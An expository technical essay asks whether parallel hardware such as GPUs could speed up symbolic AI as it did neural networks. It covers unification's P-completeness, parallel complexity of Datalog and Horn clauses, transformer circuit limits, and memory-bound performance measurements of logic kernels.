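# Would modern hardware help symbolic AI as it helped neural networks? Rule search, unification and theorem proving on parallel machines

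## The question, and the computing ideas it needs

Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit symbols and rules and applies the rules to draw conclusions. Expert systems, automatic theorem provers and programs in the logic language Prolog work this way, as did most AI research for roughly the field's first three decades. Neural networks, which learn from data and store what they learn as large tables of numbers, have since overtaken symbolic AI, in large part because hardware got faster. In 2006 NVIDIA, the main maker of graphics processors (GPUs), introduced CUDA, a platform for programming its chips to do any kind of computation. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the platform lists image classification and generative AI among the technologies that followed. Each faster generation of GPUs let researchers train larger, more capable networks on more data.

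It is much less clear whether symbolic AI could gain in the same way. In an online thread, *What if we use GPU / NPU / TPU to run Prolog*, a programmer suggests using the computing power that runs a language model to explore a million branches of logical inference for one second, and seeing how far that gets, even if 30% of the branches turn out to be duplicates.

The suggestion rests on three assumptions that can fail separately. The first is that inference splits into a million branches that can run at the same time. The second is that a GPU would run those branches well, which doesn't follow from the first, because plenty of work that splits up neatly still runs badly on a GPU. The third is that a million branches would reach conclusions that a thousand would miss. A theorem prover that finds a known proof in one second instead of sixty may still fail on every theorem it failed on before.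 Neural networks gained ability as well as speed from their hardware, which is why the "bitter lesson" (methods that can use more computation win in the long run) is a claim about both.

### Applying rules forwards and backwards

This example describes a town's water supply. Four facts record which point feeds which, and two rules define when one point supplies another. Capital letters are variables.

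```
feeds(spring, tank)
feeds(tank, fountain)
feeds(tank, pump)
feeds(pump, school)

Rule 1:  supplies(X, Y)  if  feeds(X, Y)
Rule 2:  supplies(X, Z)  if  feeds(X, Y) and supplies(Y, Z)
```

Suppose someone wants to know whether the spring supplies the school. A program that reasons forwards starts from the facts and applies every rule wherever it fits. In the first round Rule 1 yields four conclusions, one for each fact. In the second round Rule 2 combines the facts with those conclusions and adds three more: the spring supplies the fountain, the spring supplies the pump, and the tank supplies the school. The third round adds the conclusion that the spring supplies the school. A fourth round adds nothing new, so the program stops.

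The conclusions within a round don't depend on each other, so a parallel machine could derive them all at once. But the rounds have to run in order. With these two rules, a single pipe running through a thousand points would need about a thousand rounds, no matter how many processors the machine had.

Many of the strongest theorem provers work forwards on a much larger scale. They begin by assuming the opposite of what they should prove. Then, as *Coming to Terms with Quantified Reasoning* (Kovács, Robillard and Voronkov, 2016) describes, they repeatedly pick an inference, apply it and add the conclusion to their stock of formulas until they find a contradiction, which completes the proof. The stock grows at every step, and practical provers spend part of their effort deleting formulas that simpler ones have made redundant.

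A program that reasons backwards starts from the goal, supplies(spring, school). Rule 1 needs the fact feeds(spring, school), which is missing. Rule 2 needs some point that the spring feeds and that supplies the school. The spring feeds only the tank, so the new goal is supplies(tank, school). Rule 1 fails again, and there are now two candidates for Rule 2, the fountain and the pump. The program tries the fountain, finds that it feeds nothing, and goes back. It then tries the pump, and Rule 1 succeeds because the pump feeds the school. Prolog searches this way, one branch at a time. Rule search means looking for a chain of rule applications that leads from known facts to a goal, whether the program works forwards from the facts or backwards from the goal.

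Trying the fountain and the pump at the same time would be an obvious use for a second processor. *Parallel Execution of Prolog Programs*, by Gupta, Pontelli and colleagues, lists this freedom of choice among the reasons researchers saw logic programs early on as promising candidates for parallel machines. But the water example never has more than a handful of branches open at once. A large rule base may have millions, or it may have one long chain of steps with a few alternatives, and nobody can tell which just from knowing that it is written in rules.

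### Unification

Every step above involved fitting a rule to a fact or a goal, for instance by putting "spring" for X and "school" for Z. The fitting takes more work when expressions are nested and both sides contain variables. This operation is called unification, and it means finding values for variables that make two symbolic expressions identical. Knight (1989) gives the standard definitions in *Unification*. A term is a variable, a constant, or a function symbol followed by further terms in brackets. A substitution assigns terms to variables, and a unifier is a substitution that turns two terms into the same term.

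To unify f(X, g(X)) with f(a, Y), where a is a constant, a program compares their arguments in pairs, since both terms start with f and have two arguments. The first pair, X and a, gives X = a. Substituting a for X turns g(X) into g(a), so the second pair gives Y = g(a). Both terms are then f(a, g(a)). The algorithm that J. A. Robinson published in 1965 works this way, from left to right, and applies all the values found so far before it compares the next pair. It does not unify X with f(X), since X would have to contain itself.

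Robinson proved that any two terms that can be unified have a single most general unifier, which restricts the variables no more than necessary. For f(X) and f(g(Y)), it is X = g(Y). Setting Y = a and X = g(a) would also work, but it would rule out other solutions that a later step in the search might need.

A parallel machine cannot always replace left-to-right unification with independent work on each pair of arguments, because the pairs may share a variable. When unifying f(X, X) with f(a, b), one processor can succeed with X = a while another succeeds with X = b, but the two terms do not unify because X cannot be both a and b. Unifying f(X, Y) with f(a, b) avoids this conflict unless an earlier step has made X and Y equal, which the text of the two terms does not show.

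The remedy is simple for f(X, X) and f(a, b) because only one of the terms contains variables. This is called term matching, and the machine can compare both pairs at once, then check whether the proposed values for X agree. When both terms contain variables, that check can require more unification. For example, comparing f(X, X) with f(g(Y), g(Z)) proposes both g(Y) and g(Z) as values for X. Reconciling them means unifying g(Y) with g(Z), which forces Y = Z, and that equation may conflict with another constraint elsewhere in a larger term. Dwork, Kanellakis and Mitchell (1984) showed in *On the Sequential Nature of Unification* that term matching has a good parallel algorithm, but that parallelism cannot help much with unification in general.

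That result applies within a single unification. A machine can still run ten thousand separate unifications at once, one for each candidate rule or fact, which is about as much parallel work as a GPU needs.

### How a GPU works

Engineers design the core of an ordinary central processor (CPU) to run one sequence of instructions, or thread, as fast as possible. According to NVIDIA's comparison, a CPU runs a few tens of threads at a time, while a GPU runs thousands, each more slowly. A CPU spends more of its transistors on controlling the program's flow and on caches, which keep recently used data close by. It also predicts which way a branch in the program will go and starts executing that path before the outcome is known. NVIDIA's *Advanced Kernel Programming* explains that GPU cores don't predict branches and that they issue instructions in order. In exchange, a GPU can do much more arithmetic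 and move bulk data much faster than a CPU of similar price and power draw. The CPU's design is better for a single chain of deduction, in which each step depends on the one before.

A GPU consists of many multiprocessors, each of which handles threads in groups of 32, called warps. A warp executes one common instruction at a time. When its threads take different branches of an if-else, which is called divergence, the warp runs one branch after the other and switches off the threads that didn't take the current one. LSU's *GPU Microarchitecture Note Set 6* gives an example in which odd-numbered threads add ten and even-numbered threads subtract ten, so half the warp idles at each step. In the worst case, all 32 threads take different paths and the warp runs 32 times slower. Newer GPUs track each thread's position in the program separately and can regroup threads more flexibly, but a warp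 still executes only one common instruction at a time.

Unification tends to cause divergence. If the 32 threads of a warp each receive a different pair of terms, one soon reaches a variable, another a constant that fails to match, and a third a nested term that it has to open up. Different warps do not interfere with one another, so a programmer can give each job its own warp. *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* (Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman, 2026) does this for a Boolean reasoning task. Each job must then contain enough uniform work for 32 threads.

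The other difficulty is the time it takes to read memory. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran, 2025) timed reads from scattered addresses, where each read had to finish before the next could start. A read from main GPU memory took about 659 clock cycles on NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip, and about 877 on the RTX 5080, a consumer one. An arithmetic instruction that had to wait for the previous result took 4 cycles, so the H100 could do about 160 dependent arithmetic steps in the time one read took. Reads from the nearest cache took 30 to 40 cycles, but this helps only when the data are already there. A program that follows one link after another through a nested term behaves much like this test.

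GPUs fill the wait for memory with other work. The chip keeps the working state of every active warp in place, so switching between warps takes no extra time. When one warp stalls on a read, the scheduler issues an instruction from another, provided one is ready. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's B200, a data-centre GPU of the Blackwell generation, has 148 multiprocessors. Each can hold 64 warps, according to NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture*, so the chip can hold 9,472 warps, or 303,104 threads, at once. A program can run well without filling every place, but one that offers a few dozen jobs leaves nearly the whole chip idle. Nadel and colleagues add that each job's private data occupy memory for as long as the job lasts, so the size of those data limits how many jobs fit. A branch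 of a rule search has to carry its variable values and its unfinished goals, and both can grow as the search goes deeper.

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying it by large tables of learned weights, layer after layer, and applying a simple function to the results between layers. Training uses the same kind of multiplication to work out how to change each weight to reduce the error.

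Matrix multiplication suits a parallel machine about as well as any work could. The same few steps produce every entry in the product, each entry can be computed independently of the others, and the numbers to be read are known in advance. NVIDIA has added special units for this operation, and Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran measured them running at 96% or more of their theoretical peak. In the search for the school's water, by contrast, each match determined which fact to read next.

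### Measuring a gain

"Faster" can mean lower latency, the time to finish one task, or higher throughput, the number of tasks finished per second. Improving one can worsen the other. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran ran the language model Mixtral-8x7B on a B200 with inputs of 2,048 tokens (word fragments). A single input took 12.3 milliseconds and a batch of 32 took 89.3 milliseconds, so each input in the batch waited about seven times as long for its result, while the chip processed about 4.4 times as many tokens per second. Throughput matters to someone with a million small queries, but latency matters to someone trying to prove one hard theorem. Batching helps with that theorem only if it breaks into many tasks.

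Speed-up is the time the baseline takes divided by the time the parallel version takes. The number means little unless we know what the baseline is. Nadel and colleagues point out that earlier attempts to speed up their Boolean task on GPUs reported gains only over simplified CPU programs the experimenters had written themselves, not over the methods in the best CPU solvers.

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, gave the argument in the 1960s that sets a ceiling on all this. Let p be the share of the baseline's running time that goes to work which can run in parallel, and N the number of processors. Then

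speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose a rule engine spends 90% of its time matching rules against facts, and the matching splits perfectly over 1,000 processors. The speed-up is 1 / (0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. With infinitely many processors it would be 10. The remaining tenth of the work, such as choosing which conclusion to pursue next, now takes nearly all the running time.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed problem size. If people use a larger machine for a larger problem, and only the parallel part grows, then p rises and so does the limit on speedup. This happened with neural networks, as the networks and their data grew along with the chips. A rule base can grow too, but new rules may make the search longer instead of wider, and extra processors don't help with the added length.

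### What each kind of evidence can settle

Complexity theory helps determine whether symbolic operations can run in parallel at all. Its theorems apply to every possible program for a problem, on future machines as well as today's. But they concern the hardest cases and ignore constant factors, so even if a theorem about unification is discouraging, parallel hardware could still make it fifty times faster on the rule bases people use.

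Profiling means measuring a chip while it runs a program. It shows where the program spends its time and how much arithmetic it does for each byte it fetches from memory. Profiling can explain why existing symbolic programs run badly on a GPU, but it can't show that a rewritten program would also run badly.

The best evidence on whether GPUs help in practice comes from controlled speed tests on rule engines, Boolean solvers and theorem provers, including tests of methods that recast logic as the regular arithmetic GPUs are good at. Each test settles the question only for the problems and baseline it used, so extending its result to other kinds of reasoning takes further argument. The history of parallel Prolog and of machines built specially for logic covers hardware that suited symbolic work much better than GPUs do. That evidence is harder to interpret, because a project can lose its funding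 or fall behind cheaper ordinary processors even if its technical idea is sound.

None of these is a good measure of ability. A more useful test is to run old and new solvers on both old and new computers and count the problems each combination can solve. This separates the gains due to hardware from those due to better algorithms.

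## What complexity theory says about parallel unification and deduction

Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the work grows as the input gets longer. A problem is in the class P if some program solves every input of size n in at most n², n³ or some other fixed power of n steps. Sorting a list, finding a route through a network and unifying two terms are all in P, and a single processor handles them well. A GPU helps with such a problem only if thousands or millions of processors can solve it far faster than one.

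Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, use a class called NC to define "far shorter". A problem is in NC if a parallel machine can solve it in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of log n, with a number of processors that is at most a fixed power of n. Sorting is in NC. The machine assigns a processor to every pair of items, and each processor records which of its two items is larger. For each item, the machine then counts the smaller items by adding the results in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, which takes about log n steps. The count gives the item's position in the sorted list. With a million processors, sorting a thousand items takes about a dozen steps, while one processor needs about 10,000.

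Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of many by taking their jobs in turn. Nobody has shown whether every problem in P is also in NC. In 1995 Greenlaw and colleagues knew of no problem in P that anyone had proved to be outside NC, and Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, still had to assume that such problems exist. Theorists have, however, identified a long list of P-complete problems. A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel program can translate every other problem in P into it. An NC algorithm for any P-complete problem would therefore put all of P in NC.

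The model case is the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates from given true or false inputs. A single processor works through the gates in order. A parallel machine can evaluate every gate whose inputs are available, but a deep circuit may have only a few such gates at a time, and nobody has found a parallel method that is fast on all deep circuits. Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that the problem is P-complete. Roughly, a computer is a circuit, so any program that runs for a reasonable number of steps can be unrolled into a circuit of reasonable size. A fast parallel method for circuits would therefore be a fast parallel method for running any such program. The best general methods that Greenlaw and colleagues reported cut T steps to about T/log T or √T, depending on the type of machine, and need an exponential number of processors.

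### How unification can imitate a circuit

Dwork, Kanellakis and Mitchell's theorem in *On the Sequential Nature of Unification* is that unification is P-complete. To see where the difficulty comes from, it helps to begin with an easier problem that unification also contains. Hains (1989), in *Parallel Algorithms for Free and Associative-Commutative Unification*, showed how to use unification to find out whether two points in a network are connected. Each point gets a variable, and each link puts the variables for its two ends in matching places in the two terms. For a spring, a tank and a pump in a row, with S, T and P as their variables, the terms are

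```
f(S, T, a, P)
f(T, P, S, b)
```

The first two places force S = T and T = P. The other two set S to the constant a and P to the constant b. Chained together, these equalities require a to equal b, so the terms don't unify, which means the points are connected. Parallel machines can handle this sort of chain, since connectivity is in NC and the standard method takes about log² n steps with about n³ processors.

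Nested terms add another kind of step, in which the machine infers from g(s) = g(t) that s = t. *On the Relationship of Congruence Closure and Unification* (Kanellakis and Revesz, 1989) describes unification as repeating both kinds of step, passing equalities along chains and opening terms to equate their arguments, until neither yields anything new. Opening a term can produce an equality that completes another chain, which then gives the machine another term to open.

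That is enough to build gates. Dwork and colleagues started from circuits with only AND and OR gates, whose evaluation is still P-complete. A toy version with two AND gates shows the idea. The first gate combines inputs p and q, and the second combines the result with r. When all three inputs are true, the terms are

```
f(U,    U,       V)
f(g(V), g(g(a)), g(b))
```

The three places stand for p, q and r. The first two require U to equal both g(V) and g(g(a)), so V must equal g(a). That equation is the output of the first gate. The third place requires V to equal g(b), which would make a equal to b, so unification fails. Failure stands for the output "true". q is made false by replacing the second U in the first term with a new variable W that appears nowhere else. V then no longer has to equal g(a), so it can take the value g(b) and the terms unify. Making p or r false in the same way also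 lets them unify. For an OR gate, two places in the terms can each be enough to force the same equation.

The shared variables U and V act as the wires. A processor working on the third place can record V = g(b) immediately, but it can't check this for a contradiction until other processors have worked out V from U. A machine can evaluate a long row of AND gates by checking that every input is true, but nobody knows a comparable shortcut for deep circuits that mix AND and OR.

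Unification stays P-complete even if the definition lets an infinitely long term solve X = f(X). Most Prolog systems skip the check for such equations because it is slow, but skipping it saves time without removing the serial part. Greenlaw and colleagues also list a P-complete version in which functions take at most two arguments and no variable appears twice in the same term, though it may appear in both terms.

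Term matching is easier to parallelize than general unification because the values it assigns to variables contain no variables themselves, so comparing two of them never produces a new equation between unknowns. Dwork and colleagues gave a matching algorithm that takes on the order of log² n parallel steps, or log n if repeated parts of the terms are written out each time instead of stored once. Kanellakis and Revesz showed that unification is also in NC if the number of variables that occur more than once stays below some fixed limit, however large the terms become.

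### How much speed-up P-completeness leaves

Because unification is P-complete, parallel hardware is very unlikely to reduce it from n steps to a power of log n. Vitter and Simons argued in *New Classes for Parallel Complexity* (1986) that a large fixed speedup was still possible. They pointed out that problems classified in theory as not parallelizable could run faster on parallel machines in practice, and gave algorithms for four of them, including unification.

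Their analysis treats the terms as a graph. Each symbol is a vertex, with an edge to each of its arguments, and repeated parts may share vertices. With V vertices and E edges, one processor needs on the order of E + V steps. P processors need on the order of

E/P + V log P

The processors share the work on the edges, but the work in the other part of the formula grows slowly as P increases. With 1,000 processors, two cases give very different results if we use base-2 logarithms and ignore constant factors.

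| Terms | Steps on one processor | Steps on 1,000 processors | Speed-up over one processor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E = 1,000,000 and V = 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 + 10,000 | about 91 |
| E = 1,000,000 and V = 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000 + 10,000,000 | about 0.2 |

In the sparse case, with as many vertices as edges, the parallel algorithm would be five times slower than a single processor. It succeeds in the dense case, but the speedup there is already close to its maximum. According to the formula, the speedup peaks at 92 with about 700 processors and falls as more are added.

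Vitter and Simons claimed the gain only for non-sparse problems, and ordinary terms are sparse. A term graph with a thousand vertices and a million edges needs symbols with a thousand arguments each, but the functions in rule bases and theorem provers usually have a handful. As Hains observed, if no function has more than k arguments, the graph can't have more than k edges per vertex, even when repeated parts are shared. A wide database record might have hundreds of fields, but if the fields hold different values, each value adds its own vertex.

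So the reply from Vitter and Simons is right about P-completeness but doesn't help much with unification as people use it. In 1989, Hains knew of no algorithm that unifies sparse terms in less than linear time on any reasonable number of processors, and conjectured, without proof, that none exists. The conjecture concerns the time for one large unification, which may not be what takes up most of a rule engine's running time.

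### Rules without unification

Could symbolic AI avoid the problem by giving up nested terms? Datalog does exactly this. Its rules have variables but no function symbols, so fitting a rule to stored facts never requires full unification. The serial behaviour comes back anyway, because rules can imitate circuits without any help from terms:

```
gate3  if  gate1 and gate2
gate4  if  gate1
gate4  if  gate2
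```

The first line is an AND gate and the other two make an OR gate. Rules of this form, with one conclusion and any number of conditions joined by "and", are called Horn clauses, and Prolog and Datalog programs consist of them. Deciding what follows from a set of Horn clauses is P-complete even when the clauses contain no variables. Unit resolution, which uses a statement known to be true or false to shorten other statements, is also P-complete. SAT solvers, which look for values that make a Boolean formula true, spend much of their time on a form of unit resolution called propagation.

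In fact, the first problem that anyone proved P-complete was a rule-search problem. Stephen Cook published the proof in 1973, and two Datalog rules are enough to express his problem. In a waterworks, they might describe which machines are running:

```
runs(X)  if  manual(X)
runs(X)  if  needs(X, Y, Z) and runs(Y) and runs(Z)
```

In this program, a machine runs if someone starts it by hand or if the two machines it needs are running. The program is P-complete in the sense that working out which machines run is as hard as evaluating any circuit, given a suitable table of which machine needs which.

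The earlier program for finding what the spring supplies looks similar, but it is in NC. Ullman and Van Gelder explained the difference in *Parallel complexity of logical query programs* (1988) with a condition called the polynomial fringe property. According to Ketsman, Albarghouthi and Koutris (2018), a program has this property if every fact it derives has a proof tree of polynomial size. The fringe is the set of the tree's leaves, where the proof reaches stored facts.

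To prove that the spring supplies a point a thousand pipes away, the program needs a thousand stored facts, one for each pipe, so the proof is long but small. The waterworks rules can produce much larger proofs. Suppose there are two machines on each level, and each needs both machines on the level below. A program that stores its conclusions reaches level 50 after deriving about a hundred facts. But a proof tree contains a separate copy of a fact for each use, so it doubles in size with each level and has about 10¹⁵ leaves at level 50.

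Small proofs help because a parallel machine can split them in the middle. If water gets from the spring to the last point, it passes some point halfway. The machine can try every possible midpoint at once, prove both halves at the same time, and split those halves again. Ten rounds of splitting cover a thousand pipes, while the original rules would need about a thousand rounds. But on a single line of a thousand points, the original rules combine a pipe with an earlier conclusion about half a million times, while the splitting method has about 166 million combinations of start, midpoint and end to try. The machine does over 300 times as much work to finish in a hundredth of the rounds, which is worthwhile only if it has processors to spare.

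Programmers can often recognise a program that parallelises well by reading its rules. If no rule has more than one condition that depends on the relation being defined, the program is linear, and every linear program has the polynomial fringe property. The supply rules are linear, but the waterworks rules aren't, because "runs" appears twice among the conditions. Some programs that aren't linear are still in NC, though. Whether rule-based reasoning parallelises well therefore depends on the rules, and some useful kinds, including tracing connections through a network, are highly parallel in theory.

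### The same test for neural networks

Neural networks gave up the ability to do long serial computations in a single pass, so if deduction is partly serial, they largely haven't avoided the problem. Language models now get some of that ability back by working step by step.

Most large language models are transformers, networks that process all the words of an input together through a fixed number of layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal compared them with circuits built from threshold gates, which test whether at least (or at most) some number of their inputs are true. The problems that such circuits can solve with polynomially many gates and a depth that doesn't grow with the input form TC⁰, a small class well inside NC. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass if the number of bits in its internal numbers grows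 no faster than the logarithm of the input length. David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to much higher precision, so the limit isn't caused only by rounding.

So no transformer of this kind can decide Horn-clause problems of every size in one pass, unless TC⁰ equals P. This holds however the transformer is trained and however many weights it has, as long as the number of layers is fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that the same limit applies to any design that is as easy to run in parallel, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff. They also stress that the proof applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so a real network may handle every Horn-clause problem that fits on a page.

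A language model can go beyond the limit by writing out intermediate steps, a method called chain of thought. It produces one token, adds it to the input, and runs all its layers again. A thousand tokens give it a thousand passes in a row, each of which can use the results of earlier ones. The TC⁰ proof covers only one pass. Liu and colleagues list fixed-depth transformers among the models that can't solve inherently serial problems, and transformers with chain of thought among those that can. But they also proved that diffusion models, which produce an output by removing noise in many small steps, stay within TC⁰ under certain conditions even with unlimited steps.

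The idea that the serial steps matter in practice has some experimental support. Liu and colleagues plot results by Aggarwal and Welleck on four sets of mathematics problems. For the same number of tokens, a single long chain of reasoning always did better than taking the most common answer from several shorter chains, which can run in parallel. This fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't prove that the problems are inherently serial, since a vote also does badly when most of the short chains make the same mistake.

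A model that reasons for thousands of tokens performs a long chain of dependent steps, as a theorem prover does, but its steps are much larger. To produce each token, a large model multiplies by billions of weights, and a GPU can do many of those multiplications at once. A step in a rule search may be one unification of a dozen symbols. Parallel hardware can therefore speed up the model a great deal without shortening its chain of steps, but it can speed up a single chain of deductions very little.

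Approximate answers can also be good enough for neural networks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve a serial problem approximately, and well enough for practical use. Unification can't be approximated in this way. Hains contrasts it with numerical arithmetic, where a fixed-length calculation gets within a known distance of the answer. In unification, changing a single symbol can stop two terms from unifying.

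Liu and colleagues conclude that hardware designers should also work on processors that run sequential code faster and spend less time moving data. If they are right, some of the hardware that would help future language models would also help symbolic programs.

### What worst-case results leave out

All these theorems describe how time grows as inputs become very large, which can be misleading in both directions. An algorithm that takes log⁴ n steps counts as highly parallel, while one that takes √n steps does not. Yet Greenlaw and colleagues calculate that √n is smaller than log⁴ n until n passes about 13 trillion. They suggest that, among algorithms with running times of this logarithmic kind, only those that take about log² n steps are practical.

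The number of processors required can be just as unrealistic. Hains describes an algorithm by Hiroto Yasuura for terms with few variables. Its running time grows as log² n + v log v, where n is the size of the terms and v is the number of different variables. Ignoring constants, a million symbols take about 430 steps with ten variables and about 1.7 million with 100,000 variables, which is no better than using one processor. To reach the lower figure, the algorithm needs on the order of n⁴ processors or more, which is at least 10²⁴ for a million symbols.

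Even term matching gains less from parallelism once communication time is counted. The log² n result assumes that any processor can reach any memory location in one step. Hains moved a matching algorithm to a square grid of n processors, each connected only to its four neighbours, and the time rose to the order of √n log² n. For a million symbols, that is about 400,000 steps on a million processors, compared with roughly a million steps on one. Hains noted that a better sorting method would reduce the time to the order of √n log n, or about 20,000 steps. A GPU has much better connections than this grid, but its memory accesses still take far more than one step.

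The worst cases may be rare in practice, though. The proof that unification is P-complete needs terms large enough to encode a whole circuit, with variables that link distant parts. A rule about pipes might have three variables and no nested terms. P-completeness also doesn't limit how well a batch of separate small unifications runs in parallel, because the individual terms don't get bigger as the batch grows. It matters again when the unifications depend on each other. Two conditions of the same rule often share a variable, and if different processors solve them, the program still has to find answers that give that variable the same value.

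P-completeness also doesn't describe the hardest part of theorem proving, which isn't known to be in P. Liu and colleagues point out that for such problems the exponential amount of work matters more than its serial order. If each choice in a search doubles the number of branches, a thousand processors let the search go about ten choices deeper in the same time, and a million processors about twenty. The online proposal to explore a million branches of inference in one second would cover every branch of a search with about twenty yes-or-no choices. To get much further, a prover needs a good basis for skipping most branches.

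## What processors do while running neural and symbolic programs

A chip can take hundreds of times longer to fetch a number than to add it to another, although the two count as equal steps in complexity theory. A program's speed therefore depends heavily on how much work the chip does with the data it fetches. Engineers measure this as arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations per byte moved to or from main memory.

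### Arithmetic per byte

Suppose a program multiplies two n × n matrices. Each of the n² entries in the product takes n multiplications and about n additions, which makes about 2n³ operations in all. If the numbers have 16 bits, or two bytes, reading two matrices and writing one moves 6n² bytes. So

arithmetic intensity = 2n³ / 6n² = n/3 operations per byte

For n = 4,096, that is about 1,365 operations per byte if every entry crosses between chip and memory only once. Real programs achieve somewhat less because the caches are small and some entries have to be read again. Adding the two matrices moves the same 6n² bytes for only n² operations, or one-sixth of an operation per byte at any size. Addition is as regular as multiplication, but it uses each number once instead of n times.

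The roofline model turns arithmetic intensity into a limit on speed:

highest possible speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit rises in a straight line and then goes flat. Programs on the slope are memory-bound, so faster arithmetic units would not help them, while those on the flat part are compute-bound.

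NVIDIA lists its Rubin GPU, now in full production, at 4,000 trillion 16-bit matrix operations per second and 19.2 trillion bytes per second of memory bandwidth. A program therefore has to do about 208 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory to reach peak speed. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices exceeds that ratio once n passes 625. Adding them can reach at most 3.2 trillion operations per second, less than a thousandth of the peak.

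That peak is for the matrix multiplication units, which symbolic programs mostly can't use. Rubin's ordinary units do at most 130 trillion 32-bit floating-point operations per second, so about seven operations per byte would be enough to use them fully.

Unification does far fewer operations per byte than even that. A program usually stores each symbol of a nested term as a small record with a name and the memory addresses of its arguments. To compare two symbols, the program fetches their records, checks whether either is a variable, and compares the names and the numbers of arguments. If each record takes 16 bytes, that is about four operations for 32 bytes, or one-eighth of an operation per byte. The program then follows the addresses to the next pair.

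Memory-bound programs can still gain from GPUs, because GPUs also have faster memory. At 32 bytes per step, the Rubin GPU's bandwidth would allow 600 billion unification steps per second. NVIDIA lists a bandwidth of up to 1.2 trillion bytes per second for the Vera CPU, which it sells alongside Rubin. That is one-sixteenth of Rubin's bandwidth, so a memory-bound program could in principle run sixteen times faster on the GPU than on the CPU.

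The roofline model assumes, however, that the program has enough reads under way to keep the memory busy. A single unification doesn't, since it can't request the next pair of records until the current pair has arrived. The scattered reads that Jarmusch and colleagues timed on an H100 took about 0.4 microseconds each, so one chain of reads can complete about 2.5 million steps per second. A program would need 240,000 separate chains to use Rubin's full bandwidth, which is close to the number of threads a large GPU can hold. A symbolic program can therefore run slowly on a GPU because it has too few independent chains, or because it has enough chains but moves too many bytes for each comparison. Datalog engines for GPUs reduce both problems by storing facts in flat tables.

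### Why neural networks suit these chips

A network's weights are stored in dense arrays, so the chip can calculate any entry's address from its row and column. The 32 threads of a warp can read 32 neighbouring numbers at once, and the program can request the next block while it works on the current one.

The order of operations is also largely the same for every input. A layer multiplies by the same matrices whether a picture shows a cat or a bus, so software can plan the memory traffic and divide up the work before the run. Exceptions include models that send different tokens through different groups of weights, but even these make only a few coarse choices, with large multiplications in between.

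Training adds a third advantage because it processes independent examples in batches. Every example in a batch uses the same weights, so the chip reads each weight once and applies it to all of them.

Finally, neural networks tolerate rounding. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 35,000 trillion operations per second for training with 4-bit numbers, nearly nine times its 16-bit speed, and the smaller numbers take a quarter of the memory. Unification has to be exact, so it can't gain speed by rounding. Recent chips are also faster at approximate arithmetic than at exact arithmetic of the same width. Rubin does up to 17,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit floating-point numbers but only 250 trillion on 8-bit integers.

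But neural networks don't always do well by the same measure. When a language model writes text for a single user, the chip multiplies one vector by nearly all the weights for each new token. Each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does one operation per byte. Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* also describes generating a token as pulling the weights and the model's stored record of the conversation through the memory system.

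A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 billion bytes. Rubin can read all of them about 137 times per second. If it reads every weight once per token, it can generate at most about 137 tokens per second for one user, even though its arithmetic units are fast enough for over 28,000.

| Work, with 16-bit numbers where it uses arithmetic | Operations per byte | Highest speed on Rubin, in trillions of operations per second |
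| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices | 1,365 | 4,000 |
| Multiplying two 300 × 300 matrices | 100 | 1,920 |
| Generating text for one user | 1 | 19.2 |
| Adding two matrices | 0.17 | 3.2 |
| Following pointers in unification | 0.125 | 2.4 |

Companies that run language models reduce this problem by serving many users at once. With 200 users, the chip reads each weight once and uses it 200 times, which brings the multiplications close to the point where arithmetic speed limits them instead of memory bandwidth. The chip must still read each stored conversation separately, because every user has a different one.

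A rule engine could do something similar by testing one rule against thousands of facts, or by answering thousands of queries in a single pass over the same facts. It gains more when the queries need the same data at the same time. Requests to a language model always use the same weights in the same order, while two proof searches that start from the same axioms may soon need mostly different data.

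### Six mixed systems on one GPU

The calculations so far concern idealised programs. In *REASON*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured six real systems that combine a neural network with symbolic or probabilistic reasoning. One was AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's solver for olympiad geometry problems. The others detect unsafe requests, write text under fixed constraints, fill in missing text, classify images, and answer logic questions. The researchers ran them on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, with Intel CPUs. They were designing a chip for such systems, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in GPUs.

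The non-neural parts took 34.8% to 63.9% of the running time. To find out why, the team used NVIDIA's profiling tools to measure typical kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs. The results for matrix multiplication and a logic kernel differed greatly.

| Measurement on the A6000 | Matrix multiplication | Logic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute throughput, as a share of the peak | 96.8% | 14.7% |
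| Use of the arithmetic units | 98.4% | 29.3% |
| Reads found in the nearest cache | 88.5% | 37.0% |
| Reads found in the second cache | 73.4% | 32.7% |
| Use of main-memory bandwidth | 39.8% | 70.3% |
| Warp efficiency | 96.3% | 54.0% |

Warp efficiency is the average share of a warp's 32 threads that are active. The logic kernel's was 54%, or about 17 threads, so divergence slowed it by a little less than a factor of two. Its compute throughput was six to seven times lower than that of matrix multiplication, which leaves memory to account for most of the gap. The caches held the data it needed only about a third of the time.

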